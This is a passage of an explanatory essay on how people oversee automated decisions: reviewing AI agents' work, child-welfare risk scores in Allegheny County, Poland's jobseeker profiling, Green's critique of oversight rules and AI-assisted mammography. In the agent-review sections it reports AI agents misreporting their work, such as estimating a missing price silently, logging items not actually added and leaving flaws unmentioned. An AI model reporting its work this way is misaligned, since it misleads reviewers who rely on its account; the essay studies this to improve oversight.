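Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk as "swing", when a leg moves through the air, or "stance", when it is on the ground. The agent gets the position of each leg tip in every frame, calculates its speed, smooths out the noise and labels speeds above a cutoff as swing and the rest as stance. These labels apply only while the fly is walking, so the agent also has to line them up with a second file that shows when it walks.

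The programming language MATLAB numbers the first item in a list 1, while Python numbers it 0. If an agent moves data from one to the other without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Suppose a leg repeatedly swings for ten frames and then stands for ten. A one-frame shift mislabels two frames in every 20, or 10%. But the leg still appears to swing half the time, so a summary of that proportion would not reveal the error.

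Ryo first checks a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should go forward as the other goes back. If they don't, something has gone wrong with the data. This check takes seconds and catches gross errors, but it misses a shift that makes both lines a frame late, because they still alternate. To catch the shift, a reviewer could compare a few labels with the video, or run the agent's code on a short clip where a person has marked when each leg lifts.

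The standard is that a label must describe the moment it is attached to. How strictly to apply it depends on the research question, so a reviewer needs to know what the labels are for. A shift of one frame hardly affects an estimate of how much time the legs spend in the air, but it could spoil a study of how quickly a leg responds to a flash of light.

### How much of the method to write down

The team disagreed about how much of the method to give the agent. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble an answer the scientists had already worked out. A minimal prompt makes the agent choose its own method, which reveals its wrong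 assumptions.

In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt than with the maximal one, but it used more text with the maximal prompt and so cost more. Ryo had expected it to produce more text with the minimal prompt because it would have to explore.

A scientist who wants an analysis, and isn't testing the agent, has no reason to worry about giving away the solution in the prompt. Writing "compute per fly, then average" also gives any reviewer, even one who has never studied flies, a rule to check the work against. But nobody can list every such rule beforehand, and Passi and Singh point out that a user who had to spell out every important detail would lose the benefit of delegating. Members of a laboratory could share the work by keeping a common list of rules and adding to it whenever a review finds a new kind of mistake.

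These are individual incidents from one laboratory. They show how such errors can escape notice, but not how common they are.

### Ninety messages for one question

The fly team found its error by going through the agent's steps, which requires a record that a person can follow. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents that was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and gave the wrong answer (the right one is Honolulu and Braintree). Their log ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer faster than they could read the log.

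Epperson and colleagues had six people with computing backgrounds look for the errors in this log and in a similar one about a baseball statistic. The readers already knew the correct answers, which real reviewers don't, but they still spent about ten of their 15 minutes per log reading before they tried to change anything. Eight other people then received a list of the errors and a tool for rewinding the agents and editing their messages. In half an hour, two of the eight got the agents to produce the right answer.

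A complete log of an agent's run includes the evidence needed to check its answer, but most of a typical log is irrelevant, so the reviewer has to search for that evidence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by agents that browse the web. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three contained anything a person needed to verify the answer. The rest were things like scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

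A log can also omit what the reviewer most wants to know, such as why the agent relaxed a constraint or trusted one source over another. Passi and Singh argue that asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor remedy because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Unsurprisingly, people skim, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

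### Whether better displays are enough

If the trouble is too much text, a better display might solve it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an existing web agent with a step-by-step log. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the log recorded three items added to a food order when the basket held two, and the participant believed the log.

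The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary with citations, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative, but the participants' explanations support it. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable. An outline of the fly analysis could have looked reasonable too, since it would show the agent loading the data, comparing speeds and reporting an average.

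For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the log and highlighted screenshots. Participants judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary log, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the study's published averages.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
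| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants' accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because they stopped rejecting right answers. They caught exactly as many wrong answers as before and were more confident about those they missed. The checklist followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

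Zhang and colleagues built a display that relies less on the agent's account. It reopens the few web pages that mattered, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, so the reviewer can see, for example, that the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and correct the search on the page. In a test with 14 people, the average time for a correctly completed task fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and participants found the work easier. They submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with the display and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The display cannot show pages the agent should have visited but didn't.

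Better interfaces therefore make review faster. An employer could use the time saved to have people check more of the agent's work, or could raise the quota. The evidence that better interfaces help reviewers catch more errors is much weaker. These studies are small and could have missed a benefit. But they changed the display while keeping reviewers' time and incentives roughly the same, so they test the effect of the interface itself. In the one controlled study that separates wrong answers from right ones, reviewers let 11 of 24 wrong answers through with either display.

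### Handing the review to another AI system

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code provides no real assurance and cannot keep up with the volume, so an independent agent should do the reviewing. People would step in only when that agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

Some evidence suggests that agents would notice things people don't. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents report with those that software maintainers fix. The agents tended to report logic errors that make a program subtly wrong, while the maintainers more often fixed visible failures and mismatches between a program and its description. The difference suggests that an agent and a person would catch more together than either would alone, although what maintainers choose to fix is not the same as what they would find if they looked. *(When) Should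 a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that reviewing agents are improving quickly but still struggle with complex changes and with bugs that take knowledge of the particular project to recognise. It recommends keeping people involved.

An AI system could also choose what the person looks at. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark from 100 software projects, each with five planted changes that altered the program's behaviour but still passed its existing tests. These changes resemble the silent defects that the Python programmers missed. Eight models, using a tool that organised the evidence, tried to find and explain the changes. Their scores for explaining them correctly ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1.

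Sun and colleagues also added review steps to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks adapted from real problems. With these steps, Codex told the user about flaws it had otherwise not mentioned. In one case, data meant for checking a model had leaked into its training. In another, two methods had received unequal search budgets, which made the comparison unfair. Five selected cases cannot show how often this would work, and the study did not test whether people then made better decisions. The review steps also depended on criteria the researchers wrote, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

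## Caseworkers, risk scores and the proposal for institutional oversight

A programmer who approves faulty billing code will probably hear about it from a customer. Officials who make decisions about families get much less feedback, because a call screener who decides not to send anyone to a child's home may never learn whether the child was safe. Governments have used software to score families, defendants and jobseekers for years. These tools produce a number or a category rather than acting as agents, and an official usually makes the final decision. Some agencies have records of how often their staff departed from the software's result, and the rates in an American county and in Poland are very different.

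### How the Allegheny hotline works

Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to screen reports of abuse and neglect in or out. If a report is screened in, a social worker investigates the family. The agency must investigate some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse. Screeners have discretion over less urgent reports, which the county's Department of Human Services calls GPS referrals (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). These include reports of a risk of harm.

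In August 2016, the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses hundreds of pieces of government data into one score. The data come from a county data warehouse. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it held more than 640 million records on about a million people, including records of jail stays, mental health services and public benefits.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the tool, which used two models. One estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from the home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score for any child in the report. If a report concerned two children with removal scores of 9 and 12 and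 re-report scores of 15 and 19, the screener would see only the 19.

If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. The family in the example would not get the label, because its 19 came from the other model. If a report did not have the label, the screener could disregard the score without asking anyone. These rules applied in 2016 and 2017, and the county replaced the first version of the tool in December 2018.

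Screeners learn a lot about a case before they see its risk score. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), they check the caller's information against official records, add missing household members and generate the score once the file is complete. The social worker who visits the home does not get the score, so that it cannot bias the investigation.

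### When the tool displayed the wrong score

For some time after the launch, a fault caused the tool to read certain inputs as zero, including parts of a family's child-welfare history. The displayed score was usually correct or close, but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared both scores with the screeners' decisions. Their data run to December 2017 and cover 11,802 reports in which a score appeared and the screener had a real choice.

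Screeners paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose different reports. Of the reports that should have been labeled "mandatory" based on the corrected scores, they screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after.

Nor did they simply follow it, as their decisions on wrongly scored reports show.

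| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all other reports | about 30% |
| All reports labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

If screeners had relied on the score alone, the first two rows would be the same. Even when the error was very large, with the displayed removal score more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to send an investigator to a family that should have had the label as when the label appeared.

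The investigations suggest that the screeners were right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were understated, but only 15% of the rest. The social workers had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced their findings.

Screeners were less successful with errors in the other direction. They investigated 57% of the families that the tool labelled by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often screeners missed the error, but it is well above the 45% average. Among families below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction when the score was too high. One possible reason is that a screener has more to fear from leaving a child in danger than from sending a social worker to a family that didn't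 need one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the information available to screeners, who had heard the call and could open the county's records. Those records still contained the correct history when the tool treated it as zero. Screeners also had time to look and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not separate the effects of these factors, and it leaves open whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. Bainbridge's account of deskilling gives some reason to doubt that they would.

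A screener could also get a case right without noticing that the score was wrong, just by giving more weight to the call and the records, but this would not fix the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But screeners might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, in which case they would have missed more.

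### Race and everyday use

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Anna Kawakami and colleagues studied what screeners at the same hotline do about racial disparities. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes the study as finding that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding its mistakes.

In apparent contrast, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The experiment suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

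The two findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool to the tool alone, whereas the experiment compared workers who had a score to workers who didn't. A worker and a score could each correct some of the other's bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening rates by race changed only slightly in Allegheny's first 17 months with the tool, falling for Black children and rising for white children.

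Wildeman (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and discussed very high or very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object in principle to using such tools.

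Staff like these would catch many of a tool's errors but gain little from it when it was right, so an agency has to measure both effects. There are signs of a modest benefit in Allegheny, where the share of investigated reports that the agency accepted for services rose from 18% to 21% after the launch.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reconstructs the scoring from documents the labour ministry had tried to keep secret. The software combined answers to 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. A higher score was supposed to mean that a person was harder to employ. Women received 1 point for being women, someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received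 4, and someone who thought the job centre should find them work received 7.

A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of training and subsidies. A total above 59 put them in the third, where almost nothing was available. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this restriction may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The third profile's one advantage was free health insurance without a duty to look for work.

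The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58% of all profiles. To make a change, a counsellor had to type a justification and was shown a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in.

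AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, gives similar reasons for the low number of changes. Staff lacked time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, though. They decided how to phrase the questions and which preset answer came closest to what the person had said. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The person being interviewed could not see which answers the counsellor ticked and had no right of appeal.

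In its training materials, the ministry also told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers. The ministry thus treated overrides mainly as a defence against dishonest claimants, and gave counsellors little encouragement to look for mistakes in the scoring.

### Why one group overrode and the other did not

| | Allegheny County, 2016–17 | Poland, 2014–15 |
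|---|---|---|
| Result the official saw | A score from 1 to 20, with a label on the riskiest reports | One of three profiles |
| Other information | The call and the county's full records | A short interview and registration data |
| Time | Enough to inspect the records | About five minutes per interview |
| Requirement for an override | A supervisor's approval, for labelled reports only | A typed justification that the ministry could inspect |
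| Overrides | 34% of labelled reports | 0.58% of all profiles |

The percentages in the last row are not directly comparable, because the American figure covers only the reports where a supervisor had to agree, while the Polish one covers everybody. Some of the gap may also come from the task, since a Polish counsellor who wanted a different result could get it by choosing different answers and then had no need to override it.

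Even so, formal authority can't explain the difference, since both groups had the right to disagree. The override procedure can't explain it either, because it was arguably more demanding in Allegheny, where the screener had to persuade another person. Overriding is harder when staff have less time. If a justification takes five minutes to write, it doubles the length of a five-minute interview, and a counsellor with 234 clients will write one only in exceptional cases. Sharing the decision probably matters too. A supervisor who approves an override takes on part of the responsibility, whereas the Polish counsellor acted alone and left a record for the ministry.

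The Polish system ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to get the questions and scoring rules and published them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use, and the government then abolished the profiles. In an official evaluation, 80% of job centres had said the system should change, but their staff could alter only individual profiles.

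### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many governments respond to the risks of such tools by requiring a person to oversee each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined these rules in 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one of which is the Allegheny tool. The documents require three kinds of oversight.

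| Requirement | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision "solely" by automated means, or extra protection for people subject to one | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone rubber-stamp the result |
| An official must have discretion to depart from the result | 14 | People usually override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | No document defines the term, and its usual components rarely improve decisions |

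Much of Green's evidence on discretion comes from police and courts. In London, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

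Guidance on "meaningful" oversight usually calls for officials who can disagree with the tool, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Weighing all the information is also difficult, because a risk score leads people to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, without noticing.

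Some regulators suggest that if officials almost never disagree with a tool, its decisions should count as fully automated. Poland's counsellors disagreed with their tool so rarely that its decisions would count. But Green points out that frequent overrides are not necessarily correct, and a rule that rewards disagreement could produce more mistakes.

Green also claims that rules of this kind do harm even if agencies obey them, because they make a doubtful tool look safe. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged the tool's flaws but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a tool can't improve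 sentencing unless it is allowed to change some sentences.

Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief called their work "sloppy, sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. This is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully.

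### What Allegheny does to the argument

The Allegheny study is some evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green mentions it in a single clause, as an exception, and contrasts it with a study in which a tool's errors made experts' judgments worse. The Allegheny study deserves more attention because it involved experienced staff making real decisions, whereas much of the research on how people use algorithms comes from experiments with hypothetical cases.

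The screeners' results also help show which parts of "meaningful" oversight matter. The screeners could disagree with the tool and had plenty of other information, but they had no explanation of the score. This suggests that an independent view of the case is more useful than an explanation of the tool's reasoning, which fits Green's evidence on explanations but contradicts the more general claim that the components of meaningful oversight do not help.

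But the Allegheny case does not justify the policies that Green criticises. Most of them would have allowed both the Polish system and the American one, because in both an official could change the result. None would have required anyone to check whether officials had the time and information to do so.

Green's claim about legitimacy gets mixed support. The county did defend its tool by pointing to human discretion, insisting that the tool does not "dictate" decisions, and the screeners' behaviour partly supports this. De-Arteaga and colleagues also praise the county for being open about the fault, and nothing in their account suggests that it blamed the screeners. However, screeners could not change which data the tool used. The tool has more records on families that have relied on public services than on families that paid privately, and having an official correct individual scores will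 not satisfy critics who object to this.

### Justify the tool, then ask the public

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, puts the burden on the agency before it starts using a tool. The process has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the tool should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the tool is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is, given what is at stake. Software can do most of the work when the decision needs little judgment and the tool is reliable. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is unreliable, and also in mixed cases unless research shows that the tool helps them.

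The report must also contain evidence that staff can oversee the tool. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency should then explain how it will monitor their work after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it. A city council could hold a public meeting and vote. A national agency could use the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and has to explain how the final rule responds to them.

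Allegheny County did part of what Green proposes. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), research, community feedback and an independent ethical review preceded the launch. The county also hired outside evaluators, one of whom studied how screeners used the tool and published the results in January 2018, more than a year after the launch. Green's second stage would go further than community feedback by giving residents a veto.

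The best evidence on the screeners came from an unplanned fault, and Green's experiments might not have produced it. Members of the public lack a screener's experience and access to county records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that even trained staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real one. An agency may therefore learn more from monitoring after the launch than from experiments beforehand.

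### A benefits office that wants an agent

Suppose a county office that pays food assistance wants an AI agent to handle renewals. The agent would read the forms, compare pay slips with wage records, email people about missing documents and close their cases if the documents didn't arrive. The vendor promises that a caseworker will approve every closure.

Green's first stage would require the office to consider these jobs separately. Sending a reminder follows a fixed rule, and a mistaken reminder does little damage. Closing a case can leave a family without food money, and it can require judgment about whether, for example, a mother who was in hospital had a good reason to miss the deadline. The office might let the agent send reminders by itself but have a caseworker decide whether to close a case.

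The office would then need evidence that caseworkers catch wrongful closures. It could take 300 old cases that the agent would close, 30 of them wrongly, and have caseworkers review the agent's decisions at their normal pace. Suppose they stop 12 of the 30 wrongful closures, so 18 families would lose their benefits by mistake. Suppose also that other caseworkers, deciding the same cases without the agent, wrongly close only 10 and do no worse on the other 270. The agent would then fail the test, even though a person approved every closure.

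The office could spot some problems before running any experiment. If the agent proposes 120 closures a day and a proper check takes four minutes, the checks will fill one caseworker's eight-hour day. The Polish case suggests another problem, which is that tired staff will approve closures if approving takes one click and rejecting requires writing a paragraph. The office could require a sentence of explanation either way, or have the agent gather the evidence for keeping a case open before a caseworker sees it.

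In the second stage, the office would publish the results and ask the county's elected officials for approval. CDT (2025), a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI in public benefits, argues that current recipients in particular need a meaningful say in such decisions. They may know what the test leaves out, such as how often the post arrives late or how many people share one email address.

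Unlike a fixed questionnaire, an agent may change after it is approved. If the vendor replaces the underlying model or gives the agent access to another database, the evidence from the old version may no longer apply. The approval would have to specify which changes require a new test.

### Cost, expertise and delay

A small county can hardly afford a research programme for every piece of software. Green would apply the process only to decisions with high enough stakes, so an agent that books meeting rooms would be exempt. The early experiments with members of the public are also cheap and quick. A state could test a tool once on behalf of all its counties, but each office would still need at least a short local trial, because staff use the same tool differently in different offices. In some Polish job centres the computer effectively made the decision, while in others its result was one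 part of a longer assessment.

Council members and ordinary residents may also lack the expertise to judge a technical report, but people could understand much of what was wrong with the Polish profiles without statistics. Once the scoring is public, anyone can see the problem with giving women an extra point or allowing no appeal against a decision. A drawback of publication is that some jobseekers used the published rules to get the result they wanted. A benefits agency may have good reason to withhold details of its fraud checks, but it has much less reason to withhold its evidence about how well caseworkers catch errors.

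Delay is the most serious of the three objections, because the existing system goes on making mistakes in the meantime. If the Allegheny tool caused the rise in investigations that led to services, delaying it by a year would have denied some families a year of better decisions. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways while it waits. It could also run the agent on live cases without acting on the results, to gather evidence. Skipping the process can also lose time. Poland took about five years to get rid of a system that campaigners and the data protection authority had criticised before it began.

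Green's argument about false security also applies to his own proposal. A council that always votes yes after receiving a report nobody has read closely would make a bad tool seem trustworthy, just as a clerk who approves everything would.

### What governments require

In 2022, Green found no policy that required an agency to test how well people and a tool work together before using it, and none that required public approval for the use of algorithms in general. Several governments outside the European Union had adopted or proposed parts of the idea. Canada's federal directive, as it stood in 2021, required an impact assessment, and required a person to make the final decision where the likely impact was high or very high. A 2020 law in Washington State required an assessment before agencies used facial recognition, and "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on it.

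Other countries followed the EU's data protection law in restricting decisions made solely by machine. Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibited them by default, with exceptions. Policies in Brazil, Bahrain, Uganda and Québec allowed them but gave the people affected protections. All of these policies leave room for the rubber-stamping that Green describes.

The nearest thing to Green's second stage was a local ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, it has required city departments to report publicly on the uses and effects of any surveillance technology they want, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. It covers only surveillance, so an agent that renews food assistance would probably fall outside it.

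## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Breast screening has already had the kind of test Green wants for government software, which evaluates people and a tool working together. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, and researchers counted the cancers missed in each group. Screening with AI did well, although laboratory experiments show that wrong advice from software easily misleads radiologists.

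### Two readers for every scan

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting. In the Swedish trial's control group, radiologists found cancer in about one woman in 200. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Programmes use a second reader because one person doing this work will miss things.

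Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so screening programmes would like software to take over some of the reading. It can sort scans by risk, mark suspicious spots for a radiologist, or replace one of the two radiologists who read each scan.

### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually prepared for the experiment. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

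| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got two or three right on average. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got five or six.

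Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done unaided, and help from the correct suggestions may explain part of the gap. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

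An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes compared the same ten readers from Britain's National Health Service with and without AI, using 60 cases. For cancers that the software failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the software.

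Experience seems to help, but how much it helps varies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software reported a false finding. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases.

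Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Teaching has not solved the problem so far. Sánchez reports a trial in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given its normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

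### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Transpara also flagged the riskiest scans, about 1% of the total, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

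The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the program could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the scan went to two readers as usual.

In the control group, radiologists double-read the scans without AI. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

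The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the interval cancer rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the counts below are calculated from those rates.

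| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a stricter test because they include cancers that screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%, and they succeeded, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

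The last row of the table is easy to misread. It shows the cancers found at screening as a share of all screening and interval cancers, which is 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in both groups, yet the AI group's total is 65 higher. Most of the extra cancers found with AI would therefore probably have gone undetected during the follow-up period without it. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have harmed the woman.

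Hernström and colleagues think much of the gain is useful early detection. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to need treatment. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows whether using AI this way saves lives.

### Why both results can be true

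Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists perform when the software is wrong, whereas MASAI counted all the results, whether the software was right or wrong. If *e* is the share of cases in which the software is wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice.

With *e* at 30%, this gives an overall accuracy of 61.7% for the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment. If the software were wrong in only 2% of cases and they were just as easy to mislead, their accuracy would be 78.5%. Overall accuracy can be high even when people catch very few of the software's errors, and they might trust the software even more if it made errors less often.

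The two studies also presented the AI's advice differently. Dratsch's radiologists saw a proposed answer on the same scale as their own, so agreeing took little effort. In MASAI, the program gave a score and some marks, and radiologists had no instruction about whether to recall the woman except for the riskiest scans.

The score still influenced the radiologists, as Hernström and colleagues intended. They wanted a "beneficial bias", in which a low score makes a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score makes them look harder. But the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the extra flag, even though the instruction favoured recall. Recalling the other 400 would have increased the total number of recalls by more than a third. Some of those 400 may have had a cancer that the software had correctly marked, but most were probably false alarms.

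MASAI does not show that radiologists caught the cancers that the software missed. If a cancer gets a low score, one radiologist reads the mammogram instead of two, and the eye-tracking study suggests that this radiologist is less likely to find the cancer. Radiologists found more invasive cancers overall with AI, but they found 31 invasive lobular cancers with it and 40 without, which hints at such a problem. These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. In the trial, the software probably helped radiologists find many more cancers than it caused them to miss.

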